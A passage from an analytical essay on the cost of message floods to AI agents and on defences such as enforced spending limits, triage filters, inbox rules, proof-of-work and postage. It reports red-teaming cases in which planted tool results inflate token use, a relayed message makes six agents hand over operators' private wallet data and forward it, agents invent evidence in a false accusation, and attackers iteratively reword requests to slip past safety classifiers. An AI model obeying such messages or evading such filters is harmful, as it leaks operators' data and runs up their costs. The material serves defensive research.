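With *P* at 2,000 and *T* at 1,000, ten calls process 65,000 tokens and twenty calls process 230,000, so doubling the calls multiplies the input by about three and a half. At the earlier price of $5 per million tokens, twenty calls cost $1.15, or 575 times the $0.002 the sender spent on its message. Many providers charge less for text they have processed recently, but the operator still pays something for the repetition.

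Zhang and colleagues observed this in a small test. They added about 400 unnecessary tokens to the first result from a document search and left the later results alone. The agent completed its task correctly, but each of the next three model calls carried just over 400 extra tokens. An operator who checks only whether the task was completed would miss the added tokens.

In the larger experiments, the attacker controlled the results of a tool that the agent already used. Of the 69 attack sessions whose price could be calculated, 51 cost more than ten cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents. Results varied a lot between models, partly because some agents stopped early. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine attempts at the crudest attack ended within two turns.

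A stranger with an email address doesn't normally control a tool that the agent trusts. But an agent that checks an offer by opening the seller's website also reads text that the seller controls, and it can return to that text repeatedly.

### One message and a hundred model calls

When agents can write to each other, a flood's victims may even pay to send its messages. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents worked for different people. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. They could post in a forum, message each other directly and trade, and a timer activated each one every few minutes.

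Researchers sent one agent a single message, presented as a relay game, that asked it to hand over private data from its operator's wallet and pass the instructions on to another agent of its choice. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all six complied. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused more than 100 model calls, billed to the victims' operators.

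In a later post, Microsoft wrote that such messages spread through more than 100 agents. That appears to be a mistake, because according to the original account, the relay test involved six agents and the whole platform had more than 100.

This changes several terms in the break-even condition. The attacker pays *c* for one message, and the victims pay for all the copies. Each copy comes from an agent the recipient may already know, which probably raises *q* and *r*. Blocking the attacker's identity no longer helps once the first victim has passed the message on.

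A second attack used up attention on a larger scale. The researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted the accusation. Some agents invented evidence of their own. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

The researchers' third attack was a small Sybil attack using three accounts with official-sounding names. All three wrote to the same agent about an invented audit, and each suggested that it confirm the story with the other two. Many of the targeted agents did so and then gave away details of private conversations. Examining a suspicious request more carefully is normally a good response, but here the agents checked the story with accounts run by the same attacker.

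A few agents did refuse. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its wording when they turned down attacks that had worked before. These are case studies without success rates, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary agent would fall for the same attacks. A fixed limit on actions, rather than the refusals, ended the relay.

### Limits that the model cannot change

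An attacker who misleads an agent about whether a task is worth continuing also misleads it about whether the spending is justified, so an operator can't rely on telling the agent to be thrifty. Two defences from autumn 2026 therefore put spending limits in the controlling program, where the model can't change them.

Zhang and colleagues have the program run four checks before each model call. On their middle setting, it stops the session in any of these cases:

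- **Size:** the input exceeds 20,000 tokens for one call or 50,000 for the session.
- **Growth:** the input has grown since the previous call by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than three times the size of the first call (the program ignores growth below 2,000 tokens).
- **Steps:** the agent exceeds five tool-using turns in a row, three tool calls in one turn or 15 tool calls in total.
- **Cost:** the session has cost more than ten cents.

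The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, middle and loose versions of these limits, and the program stopped all 41 under each version. The growth check accounted for most of the stops and raised only two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs. In a live trial, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and a provider's own limit on message size had already stopped the other two.

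The step limit was much less precise. It cut off all 60 legitimate workflows of eight to twelve steps at the sixth turn. After the researchers changed it to account for how fast the input was growing, it interrupted none of them, though the ten-cent limit still stopped seven.

The researchers tested a cost limit that could rise as an agent made progress, using 24 other tasks. With a fixed limit of ten cents, agents finished 13 tasks. In nine of the 11 failures, the agent was interrupted after completing nine of ten milestones. When the program could release up to 16 cents in return for verified progress, agents finished 22 tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the larger budget may account for much of that improvement, since they didn't test a fixed limit of 16 cents.

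An alternative is to delete old tool results so that nobody pays for them twice, but agents can then fail tasks that depend on those results. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on 12 such tasks, agents completed only two. When the program instead replaced the old results with short factual summaries, agents completed 10 of the 12 with one provider and 11 with another.

Few developers have built in such limits. The researchers examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect agents to tools, and found a working safeguard of any of the four kinds in 17. Only one project limited cost. An audit of public code can't detect limits that some operators may set elsewhere, such as in their own configuration.

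*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ties spending to progress throughout the task. If an agent has to handle a refund, for example, the controlling program first divides the job into fixed steps, such as finding the order, checking that it qualifies and issuing the refund, and decides which tools each step may use. The agent can plan freely within a step but can't add new ones. The program checks the order database to see whether a step is complete and ignores what the agent or its tools report.

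Once the earlier steps are complete, the program gives the next step a token budget based on what similar tasks needed when nobody was attacking. Each step gets this budget only once, so if the agent retries or makes a new plan, it can use only the tokens that are left.

Before every model call, the program sets aside enough tokens for the input and the longest answer the model could give. If a task has a cap of 100,000 tokens and has used 90,000, the program blocks a call with 8,000 tokens of input and up to 4,000 of output, because the total could reach 102,000. After a permitted call, the program counts the tokens actually used toward the cap and releases the rest. The total therefore can't exceed the cap, provided the program is secure and the provider's token counts are right.

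When a step runs out of tokens or keeps repeating itself, the program freezes it. The program may then restart the step from the last verified state, but only with tokens from a separate reserve, which all steps share and which is never refilled.

Chen and colleagues tried this on simulated customer-service tasks and compared it with an agent that had the same list of steps but no enforced limits. Without an attack, the limits had almost no effect. Agents running on Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks with or without them, and the limits increased token use by 0.2%. The table gives the results for the same model under the strongest version of each attack.

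| Attack | Tokens per task without limits | Tokens per task with limits | Saving | Effect of limits on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Unneeded text in several tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 14 points lower (43% against 57%) |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 5 points higher (48% against 43%) |

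The limits helped most against attacks that made the agent use the most tokens. They saved little against false errors, because these made an undefended agent use only about a fifth more than the 179,400 tokens it needed when not under attack. The reserve for restarts raised the share of tasks the defended agent completed from between 21% and 31% to between 55% and 64%, averaged over the different strengths of each attack.

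Even so, these results could satisfy an attacker who wants to stop the work. Completion fell from 76% to 43% in the worst case, partly because the spending limits protect the operator's money by making the agent abandon some tasks.

The method also works only if the program can check progress. It can check a refund, because a database records whether the refund happened. A shopping agent's program can confirm that an order exists, but it has no record of whether the agent compared the offers sensibly. The operator of a negotiating agent also cannot always list the steps in advance.

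Both defences limit the cost of one task or session, but every stranger's message to an inbox can start a new one. If each message may use up to ten cents, 1,000 messages can cost $100 without any exceeding the limit. The operator can add a daily limit, but then a flood can shut the agent down until the next day. In the earlier example of the contract that renews on Friday, the supplier would benefit if the customer's agent ran out of budget on Thursday. A limit for each sender would be fairer to other senders, as long as the supplier can't cheaply pose as a hundred senders.

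## Choosing which messages to read

A spending limit caps what a flood can cost, but the agent still has to choose which messages to spend its budget on. Triage means deciding, before careful reading, which messages to read, postpone or discard. The aim is to lower *q*, the chance of being read in the break-even condition, for unwanted messages without lowering it much for those the operator would want.

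### From fixed rules to careful reading

An agent can triage messages in stages, starting with the checks that take the least compute. Ordinary software can apply fixed rules without a model, dropping duplicates, very long messages, and offers that state a price above the operator's reservation price, which for a buyer is the highest price still worth paying. It can also check the history with a sender. Kgomo separates whether an email is relevant from whether its sender respects a refusal. Judging relevance requires reading the email, but a log of past messages is enough to find senders who kept writing after being refused.

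Some rules test the sender's behaviour. In greylisting, a mail server answers a first delivery attempt with a temporary error. Reputable servers try again after several minutes, but many spam programs don't retry because they don't keep track of failed deliveries. Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues found in *Not that Simple* (2022) that greylisting cut spam by roughly half without affecting regular mail. Greylisting would probably do less against agents that send through an ordinary mail service, because the service retries for them.

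The remaining messages go to a small, cheap classifier model that estimates how likely each one is to be worth reading. Since September 2026, companies have offered "decision models" for this kind of work. They read a text once and return a short answer, such as a yes or no with a probability. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) used several of them to screen web requests of about 600 to 700 tokens each, counting the questions put to the model. TypeSafe's Jev cost about $26 per million requests and Cloudflare's Clef about $168.

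A cheap classifier can decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to an expensive model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that this combination balanced cost and accuracy better than either part alone, although the error bars overlapped at most settings.

In the last stage, a capable model reads what is left, follows the links and checks the claims.

Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a day and the operator would want 20 of them. A filter costs $0.0005 per message and passes 95% of those 20 and 1% of the rest, which is 19 wanted messages and about 100 others. Filtering costs $5, and reading the 119 that pass carefully at $0.05 each costs about $6. The total is about $11, compared with $500 for reading everything that carefully.

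The filter stops 99% of unwanted messages, but only 16% of the 119 messages that get past it are genuine. Before filtering, unwanted messages outnumber genuine ones by 499 to 1, so even 1% of them is about five times the number of genuine ones. The agent therefore can't trust a message just because it got past the filter.

According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a filter saves money if the share of messages it settles is larger than its cost divided by the cost of the next stage. In the example that ratio is 0.0005/0.05, so the filter saves money if it rejects more than 1% of arrivals. It would need to reject a much larger share to be useful as protection.

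A filter also removes only a fixed proportion of the load, so growth in volume can cancel the reduction. If the agent can examine 200 messages a day, as in the threat model, the 119 messages that pass the filter leave room for 81 more, which growth of about 80% in unwanted mail would use up. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) works out the general case for institutions that review submissions. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays the same, permanently removing 95% of the load postpones the overload by 11.4 years. If the load doubled every month, the same cut would postpone it by just over four months.

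### When senders learn to pass the filter

The filter's 1% error rate applies to the messages it was tested on, and senders who notice that their mail goes unread have a reason to change the wording. In the table, the share of unwanted messages that get through rises while everything else in the example stays the same. The last column assumes that the agent can examine only 200 messages a day and picks them at random from those that passed the filter.

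| Unwanted messages that pass | Messages to read | Cost of reading them all, with filtering | Genuine share | Chance that a genuine message gets a careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 119 | $11 | 16% | 95% |
| 5% | 518 | $31 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 20% | 2,015 | $106 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 50% | 5,009 | $255 | 0.4% | 4% |
| No filter | 10,000 | $500 | 0.2% | 2% |

In the 20% row, an operator who pays to read everything that passes still spends much less than $500. But the earlier example's seller of $20 reports, who breaks even when *q* is 0.1, now makes a profit again and has a reason to send more. For an operator with a fixed budget, the filter already fails at 5%, because most genuine messages go unread.

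Older filters appear to be losing accuracy in this way. In *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox*, Kafasis (2026) describes dozens of nonsense emails a day getting past paid spam filters that used to work well. He points out that a long, well-written email used to deserve a look because it took effort to write, but now it takes seconds. His account covers only one inbox, but *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a broader finding that traditional detectors, including Gmail's spam filter, become substantially less accurate when a language model rewords a phishing email.

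Kisielewicz and colleagues look more closely at how a newer filter fails. Their cheap model screens web requests and flags suspicious ones for a slower examination, so an attacker tries to get a request classified as harmless. A sales agent tries to do the opposite and get its message passed on for reading. Both search for wording that makes the filter produce the result they need.

The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small classifier, with one type of attack withheld at a time. When they withheld attacks that try to reach private files, it rated 37% to 60% of them as almost certainly harmless, depending on the training run. When its training included that type, it flagged nearly all of the same requests. Jev and Clef, used without any such training, flagged at least 97.6% of every type, though their original training may have included these well-known attacks. A filter that an operator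 trains on last month's junk could likewise rate a new style of pitch as almost certainly harmless.

In another test, an attacker edited each request repeatedly, using the filter's probability as a guide. Within 300 queries, 43% of the attacks got past Jev. Many of these got through by luck, because Jev's answers vary. Jev flagged the same requests in 60% of its answers when they were submitted again. Clef let through 26% of the attacks within 150 queries, and those attacks kept getting through because Clef always gives the same answer to the same request. Clef-flash, a smaller version, eventually let through every attack it had originally flagged, typically after seven queries.

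Only 5% of the requests that fooled Jev also fooled Clef. An operator therefore gains some protection by keeping its choice of filter secret or by training one on its own mail. Anyone can practice against a public model without sending the target any messages. With a private filter, a sender has to message the target and see which messages get answers, which is slower and uses up identities.

A saboteur has an easier task, because its only goal is to reach the expensive stage. Each message costs the operator the total of the stages it reaches, as *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes for chains of models. In the worked example, a message that gets a careful reading costs 101 times as much as one that the filter stops.

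Kisielewicz and colleagues added about 3,000 characters of meaningless data to harmless requests, and Clef then flagged 97% of them. If the slow stage can examine ten flagged requests a second, it would take about 200 ordinary requests a second to fill it, but only about ten padded ones. A fixed length limit would stop the padding, but it would also refuse 7% of the legitimate requests that the researchers recorded.

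### Push and pull

An agent can do more with a message than filter it out. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2026) compares two ways of handling incoming messages. Under push, each message enters the agent's context as it arrives, and the oldest ones drop out when the context is full. Under pull, messages wait in an inbox outside the context, and the agent uses its own rules to decide what to read and remember.

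The researchers write an inbox as four decisions:

*I* = (*R*, *M*, *d*, *V*)

| Symbol | Decision | Options |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | What to read | Arrival order, batches, folders by category, newest first, messages with deposits first, closest match to the agent's published interests, or the model's choice from one line per message |
| *M* | What to remember | Forget the oldest, summarise older messages, keep whole conversations, let the model choose, or keep a list of promises |
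| *d* | What a sender pays for priority | Nothing, or a refundable deposit |
| *V* | What a reply may reveal | Yes or no, yes with one condition, yes with a private limit such as a top price, or all the private information |

At each step, the agent has a queue *Q* of waiting messages and a context *K* that holds what it remembers. (These capitals are unrelated to the lowercase letters in the break-even condition.) The agent reads a selection *A* = *R*(*Q*) of at most *b* messages. Its next context is *M*(*K* ∪ *A*), which is what the memory rule keeps from the old context and the new messages, up to *C* tokens in total. *R* and *M* are separate because an agent can read a message, forget it, and need it later.

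The agents had two kinds of task. In one, agents with private calendars negotiated over several rounds to schedule meetings. In the other, an agent had to find enough others with the same private interest before its request expired. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

#### Forgetting a refusal

For the memory test, one agent organised between two and 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees. After two rounds of replies, the researchers picked a meeting at random and asked the agent to propose new times for it. With 20 meetings and a full memory, the agent that forgot its oldest messages had lost the replies containing rejections, so 97% of its proposals repeated times that invitees had already rejected.

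With the same amount of memory, keeping whole conversations lowered the figure to 80%, and letting the model choose what to keep lowered it to 58%. An agent that kept everything repeated itself only about 11% of the time, but used 10.5 times as many tokens as one that could fetch exactly the conversation it needed. With two meetings, all the rules did about equally well.

The best memory rule depended on the agent's role. An agent that received 20 invitations had to avoid promising the same hour twice, but its promises were scattered across conversations. Even when it could see every earlier reply, in 60% to 69% of cases it offered hours it had already promised. Giving it a short list of promised hours cut this to 28%.

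These percentages depend partly on the wording of the agent's instructions. An earlier gap between full memory and perfect recall disappeared when the researchers corrected those instructions. The basic problem should apply to any negotiating agent under push, because a flood can harm the agent by forcing useful messages out of its context, without persuading it of anything.

#### Reading 4, 8 or 16 messages out of 32

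The experiment compared reading rules by giving an agent 32 messages, one of which was a request it needed to answer. The agent could read 4, 8 or 16 of them. Eight competing messages also carried deposits, so a deposit alone didn't identify the request. Each cell shows how often the agent read the request, how often it gave the right answer, and how many tokens it used per decision.

| Reading rule | 4 reads | 8 reads | 16 reads |
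|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% / 52% / 500 | 21% / 58% / 630 | 53% / 72% / 753 |
| Deposits first | 39% / 68% / 434 | 92% / 89% / 382 | 100% / 98% / 371 |
| Closest match | 49% / 80% / 410 | 53% / 87% / 521 | 81% / 89% / 598 |
| Model chooses | 77% / 93% / 1,177 | 79% / 95% / 1,264 | 96% / 95% / 1,341 |

The answers were yes or no, and an unread request counted as a no, so an agent could be right without reading anything useful. This is why reading the newest messages first scored 52% with four reads. Each score is based on 100 cases, and the researchers treat differences under five percentage points as noise.

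When the agent could read only four messages, letting the model choose them found the right message far more often than any other rule. But an agent that read all 32 messages was also right 93% of the time and used only 740 tokens. The messages were so short that choosing among them used more tokens than reading them. Selecting from one-line previews can save tokens only when reading a message carefully takes far more tokens than previewing it, as when the agent has to follow links and check claims.

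Nine messages carried a deposit, so an agent that read four of them at random would find the right one 44% of the time, close to the 39% in the test. An agent with 16 reads could read all nine. It matched the accuracy of an agent that received only the right message, and used half as many tokens as reading everything would.

In another version, the messages were offers with prices, and each agent had a private budget. The model chose to read unaffordable offers as often as affordable ones and applied the budget only when it replied. If offers state their price in a standard field, a fixed rule can remove the unaffordable ones without a model call.

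Reading in batches could keep a shopping agent from accepting the first proposal. If the agent has to collect, say, five offers before paying, a fast seller loses most of its advantage. But this slows every purchase, and one seller with five accounts could supply all five offers. In the inbox study, batching also lost many requests that had to pass through several agents, probably because some expired while they waited.

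#### Larger societies and longer paths

The researchers then simulated societies of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 agents. In each, 24 agents shared an interest, and one requester had to find ten of them while unwanted messages filled every inbox. Agents that read in arrival order found nobody. When agents read messages with deposits first and the requester had a directory or a matching service, the requester found about 60% of the 24 at every size. It formed a group in roughly half the societies.

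The researchers chose enough traffic to guarantee the zero for arrival order, so that result isn't a discovery. Agents with identical information shared one answer from the model, so a run with 16,000 agents needed only 6 to 23 model calls. The experiment therefore tests how the inbox rules behave at scale, but not how 16,000 independently reasoning agents would behave.

When only some agents gave priority to messages with deposits, searches that relied on forwarding requests from agent to agent lost the largest share of their matches. The test used the contacts in a real email network of 1,005 people. A requester wrote to four agents, and each could forward the request to two of its own contacts, for up to four or five steps. When only half the agents gave priority to deposits, direct search found 42% as many matches as when all of them did, and forwarded search found 5% as many. A forwarded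 request passed through 3.7 inboxes on average, so if each agent has an even chance of reading it, only about 8% of requests get to the end. When three quarters of the agents gave priority to deposits, forwarded search still found only 28% as many matches as when all of them did.

Sorting messages into folders did badly here even without unwanted traffic, because the model often put genuine requests in the junk folder. A mistake at one inbox cut off everyone further along the path. An operator who tightens a filter to save money may therefore make other people's agents harder to reach too.

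#### Attackers who pay

Deposits worked so well in most of these runs mainly because only genuine senders posted them. In other runs, attackers posted deposits too. Attackers who posted half the required deposit gained no priority. When they posted the full amount, the inbox went back to arrival order, and when they posted twice that, the agent read none of the genuine requests. A fixed deposit protects an agent only if attackers can't afford it or don't expect to profit from posting it.

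In this study, a sender got the deposit back only if the agent read and answered the message. An honest sender whose message went unread because of a flood would also lose the deposit.

Beyond this, the attackers didn't adapt. They didn't adjust their deposits in response to the inbox or write messages to fool the model that selected what to read. Sreedhar and colleagues name both as open questions. The searches against Jev and Clef suggest that messages written to fool the model could matter a lot, because a model that picks messages from one-line previews is also a filter, and senders can learn what it lets through. Both tasks were simulations with models from a single provider, so the ranking of the rules in the table may not hold for other agents or for real mail.

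### What triage costs honest strangers

The filter in the worked example loses one genuine message in 20 on average, but it could lose every message from a particular sender. Kisielewicz and colleagues checked 21 websites with at least 50 harmless test requests each. Jev flagged no requests from 11 of them but 88% of those from another, whose software had added a stray pair of curly brackets. An honest stranger whose messages have a similar quirk might be unable to reach any agent that uses the same filter, even by writing again.

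Early stages that use little compute add to the risk because whatever they remove never reaches the later stages. When Kisielewicz and colleagues put a standard set of fixed rules in front of Jev, the combination flagged 73% of recent attacks, compared with 98% for Jev alone. The rules had given many of the missed attacks a suspicion score of zero. In an inbox, an honest message that breaks an early rule is similarly lost, however good the final model is.

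Email providers have made this mistake on a large scale. *Hamfighting* (Harley, 2006) recounts complaints that the American provider Verizon rejected mail from whole blocks of internet addresses. People claiming to be insiders said this cut off all mail from large parts of Europe and Asia. After a class action, Verizon offered compensation to customers who had lost legitimate mail over about seven months. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that critics called blocklists that excluded entire regions or providers "digital redlining".

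#### Known contacts

The strictest way to treat strangers is to ignore them. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes this as the default for direct messages to OpenClaw, an agent that people reach through chat apps. An unknown sender receives a code, and the agent ignores the sender until the owner approves the code. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel can have only three requests pending. This protects the token budget almost completely. But if the agent turns away further requests while three are pending, someone with three accounts could keep honest strangers from requesting approval.

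An agent can extend the list by looking at who knows whom. *Sorting e-mail friends from foes* (Ball, 2004) describes a method that sorted email by each sender's network of contacts. It classified only about half of all messages, but it classified those correctly. Strangers with no shared contacts would probably be in the unclassified half, so they would still need another way to reach the agent.

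Known contacts can also send harmful messages. A contact list might not have stopped the message in Microsoft's relay experiment, because the victims passed it on.

#### Quotas

A quota lets strangers send messages but limits how many each can send. Naito reports that in 2026 the preprint site arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. He favours such limits because they don't require anyone to judge content. If AI judges the submissions, the institution has to accept its errors, and if people judge them, they use up the time the limit was meant to save.

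For its 2027 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICLR lets each author submit at most 20 papers. A group of authors who have never published at a major venue may submit only one. If authors don't withdraw the extra papers, ICLR rejects papers at random until everyone is within the limit.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulated the rule for new authors. The rule blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of reviewing hours. Authors who had just entered the field made up about 29% of the pool but led 76% of the blocked papers, although the simulation gave them the same range of ability as everyone else. A past acceptance was a weak sign of quality because reviewing is so noisy. Authors who had one were only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the rest.

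Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated a staged alternative. Out of every 1,000 papers, an AI check removes 200, readers rank short summaries of the other 800, and only the best 300 get full reviews. This took about 3.4 hours per paper and accepted 95.5% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with six hours and 74% under the current system. The simulation assumes that readers can judge a summary about as reliably as a full paper, which nobody has measured. Still, the result gives some reason to prefer a brief look at every stranger's message to a rule that turns most strangers away unread.

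#### Random sampling

When an agent picks messages at random, senders can't improve their chances of being read through wording or hurt them by writing in an unusual style. Attackers also have no filter to learn. But senders can get more chances by sending more messages, and the agent uses most of its reading budget on junk.

The table compares these rules for the day in the worked example, which has 10,000 messages, 20 of them genuine, and 200 careful readings. It assumes each genuine message comes from a different stranger.

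| Rule | Chance that an honest stranger gets a careful reading |
|---|---|
| Known contacts only | None, until the owner approves the stranger |
| One message per sender, with all the junk coming from 100 accounts | 100% |
| One message per sender, with every junk message coming from a new account | 2% |
| Random sampling | 2% |
| Filter that passes 1% of junk | 95% |
| The same filter after senders have learned to get 20% through | 9% |

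The quota works perfectly against a hundred accounts, which is the best result, but does nothing against a sender who opens a new account for each message, which is one of the worst. Its value therefore depends on how much a new account costs.

An agent can also combine the rules by reading messages from known contacts first and using the filter to choose among strangers' messages for the remaining places. A growing flood then reduces strangers' chances of being read without crowding out the contacts.

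Random sampling can also be used to check the filter, but it is expensive. In the example, the filter discards about 9,880 messages a day, and one of them is genuine. Reading a random 100 of the discarded messages costs $5 and has about a 1% chance of finding the genuine one. Even if the filter discarded half the genuine messages, the same check would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of them on a given day.

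The operator can check the filter more cheaply by sending it messages whose correct answers are already known. Kisielewicz and colleagues gave Jev the same 500 test requests every week for a month, and its probabilities barely moved. When TypeSafe released a new version, the probabilities for 19 of the 500 requests crossed 50%. An operator could do the same with 500 honest messages from strangers, which would cost 25 cents per check in the worked example. The check would miss problems with any kind of honest message the operator didn't think to include.

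## Charging senders for attention

With triage, the receiving agent has to work out which messages deserve reading. A charge shifts part of that job to the sender, who already knows what the message contains. A charge raises *c* or *f* in the break-even condition, and a small increase can be enough to deter a sender. The seller of $20 reports, for example, gives up once each message costs an extra 0.8 cents. The charge could be computation, a non-refundable fee, or a deposit that the recipient returns if the message is welcome.

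### Paying in computation

Dwork and Naor made the first proposal in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). They suggested that the sender's computer should solve a small puzzle for every email. The puzzle should take, say, ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Solving a thousand puzzles should take about a thousand times as long as solving one.

To make the puzzle, the sender's software condenses the message's text, the time and the recipient's address into a short number. It then solves the puzzle for that number. Because the number depends on the address, an answer for one recipient doesn't work for any other. The recipient's software rebuilds the number, checks the answer, and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date.

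In one version, the sender must find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. Checking an answer takes a single multiplication, but finding the answer takes about a thousand multiplications for a 1,024-bit prime, using the best method Dwork and Naor knew.

Each user would keep a list of frequent correspondents, who wouldn't have to solve the puzzle. A few trusted intermediaries would hold a secret shortcut to the puzzle and, for a fee, use it for welcome bulk mail, such as a conference announcement. Dwork and Naor suggested that the fee could go to the recipients.

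Adam Back independently proposed a simpler puzzle in 1997, and *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes it in full. The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The sender writes a line containing the recipient's address, the date and a counter, and computes its hash. If the hash doesn't begin with enough binary zeros, the sender changes the counter and tries again. Each additional zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient computes one hash to check the result and keeps a list of recent lines so that nobody can use one twice.

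Back noticed that a saboteur could spend a year computing lines all dated for the same day, then send them all at once. If each line also had to include an unpredictable public value, such as that week's winning lottery numbers, nobody could prepare more than a week ahead.

When sender and recipient are connected at the same time, the recipient can also set the puzzle itself and make it harder during busy periods. An agent's inbox could use this to accept messages from strangers without requiring a puzzle when traffic is low.

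### Why one puzzle for everyone fails

Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated in 2004 how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They assumed that each of a spammer's computers costs up to $1 a day to run and that the spammer wants another $1 a day in profit from each. Spammers had at one time charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, and at that price each computer needs to send 2,000 emails a day. To keep a computer from sending that many, each puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds.

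Many spammers sent email from other people's computers, which they had taken over with viruses. Laurie and Clayton assumed there were a million such computers. Bringing spam down to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would mean limiting each one to 250 emails a day, so every email would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which is well below both limits, but honest senders vary a lot. Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. After allowing for slower computers, they found that the daily limits would have stopped 0.6% or 1.6% of customers from sending their usual mail, depending on the limit. Many people also switched on their computers only shortly before writing, while a spammer's computer could solve puzzles all day.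 Measured by the hour, the puzzles would have hindered 5% or 13% of customers.

The problem is similar for the seller of $20 reports. If a computer costs $1 a day, 0.8 cents buys about eleven and a half minutes of computing, so an honest agent that sends 60 messages a day would spend eleven and a half hours a day on puzzles. Someone using hijacked computers would pay nothing for the same work.

Back objected that the calculation ignored the option of charging senders only when they first contact someone. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this might change the result but would add many complications. An agent that already keeps a list of known contacts has dealt with some of these complications.

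In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) proposed making the puzzle's difficulty depend on the sender's record. In the simpler of their two versions, a new internet address starts with puzzles that take 350 seconds. After 14 emails that the spam filter doesn't flag, the time drops to ten seconds. A flagged email raises it back to 350 seconds for the next 14. In their simulation, the filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, and honest senders spent 52.

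The rule doesn't need such a good filter. If the filter flags each email with probability *g*, the average time is roughly

10 + 340 × (1 − (1 − *g*)^14) seconds

Even if the filter recognised only one spam email in five, spammers would need about 335 seconds of computing per email. But honest newcomers would need about 82 minutes of computing for their first 14 emails, and an agent that writes to only a few strangers would never qualify for the reduced computing time. Spammers could also still use other people's hijacked computers to do the work.

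### Proof that a model took part

A puzzle for agents can test reading instead of arithmetic. Xu and Li (2026) note in *Proof-of-Agentness* that many websites now welcome AI agents as users, but that ordinary scripts can use the same entrances to submit junk without paying for a model. They therefore want websites to be able to ask for evidence that a language model took part in an interaction.

In this method, the website keeps a private collection of story templates with matching questions. For each visitor, it picks a template and fills in random names and facts. Because the website chose the facts, a short program can compute the answer. The visitor sees only the finished text, typically about 800 words, and has to read it to answer the question.

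Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, and the weakest scored 85%. Two scripts that relied on keywords and fixed patterns scored 21% and 4%. The better script would get through after about five attempts on average, so the website also has to limit retries or remove the easier questions. Creating and checking a challenge took the website about a third of a millisecond.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour on a shopping site, without setting them a challenge. Their four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, but the human data came from only twelve people at one institution.

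The challenge can stop a simple script, which can't answer it, but a flood of model-driven agents can answer it easily. Every agent on iLands would have been entitled to pass. Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent also meets the requirement, just as malicious people solve CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep programs out.

The only remaining deterrent is the cost of answering. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per challenge. At the earlier price of $5 per million tokens, that costs 0.82 cents, just enough to make the report seller's business unprofitable. But the seller can choose the cheapest model that passes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a lightweight model, answered all 100 questions correctly. At an assumed 20 cents per million tokens, it would add only about 0.03 cents to the cost of each message.

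A sender might also use a model to pass one challenge and a script for everything else. Xu and Li warn that this spreads the work of passing the challenge over many operations. To hinder a flood, the website would have to challenge almost every message, including those from honest agents.

### Postage

A monetary fee is harder to avoid than a puzzle. Bill Gates once suggested email postage of a penny or less. One cent is more than a thousand times what the Storm botnet earned per pharmacy email in 2008, so postage at that rate would have made the campaign unprofitable.

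A one-cent stamp would do much less against tailored messages, because the automated phishing emails in the 2024 estimate earned about $1.72 each. Agents can write these higher-earning messages cheaply, which has made postage less effective.

Honest senders have to pay too. In 2004 workshop slides, Laurie and Clayton estimated that charging one cent per email would cost $91 billion a year. Postage also discourages people who have little to gain from writing, such as someone who wants to report a mistake on a website. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) point out in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* that any flat tax on messages can block one that is worth a lot to the recipient but little to the sender, while allowing a harmful one from a sender with a lot to gain.

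They also cite an experiment in which people had to pay for email stamps. Senders became more selective and wrote fewer messages, but recipients didn't treat a stamp as a sign that a message was valuable.

#### A market in which everyone has an agent

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulation of what a price can do when all senders are honest. Customers looked for contractors for jobs from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Each customer had six hidden weights, adding up to 1, for how much they cared about each of six qualities in a contractor. A match required both sides to value it above a threshold. The simulation scored a match by how well the contractor's qualities fitted the customer's weights, minus the cost of searching.

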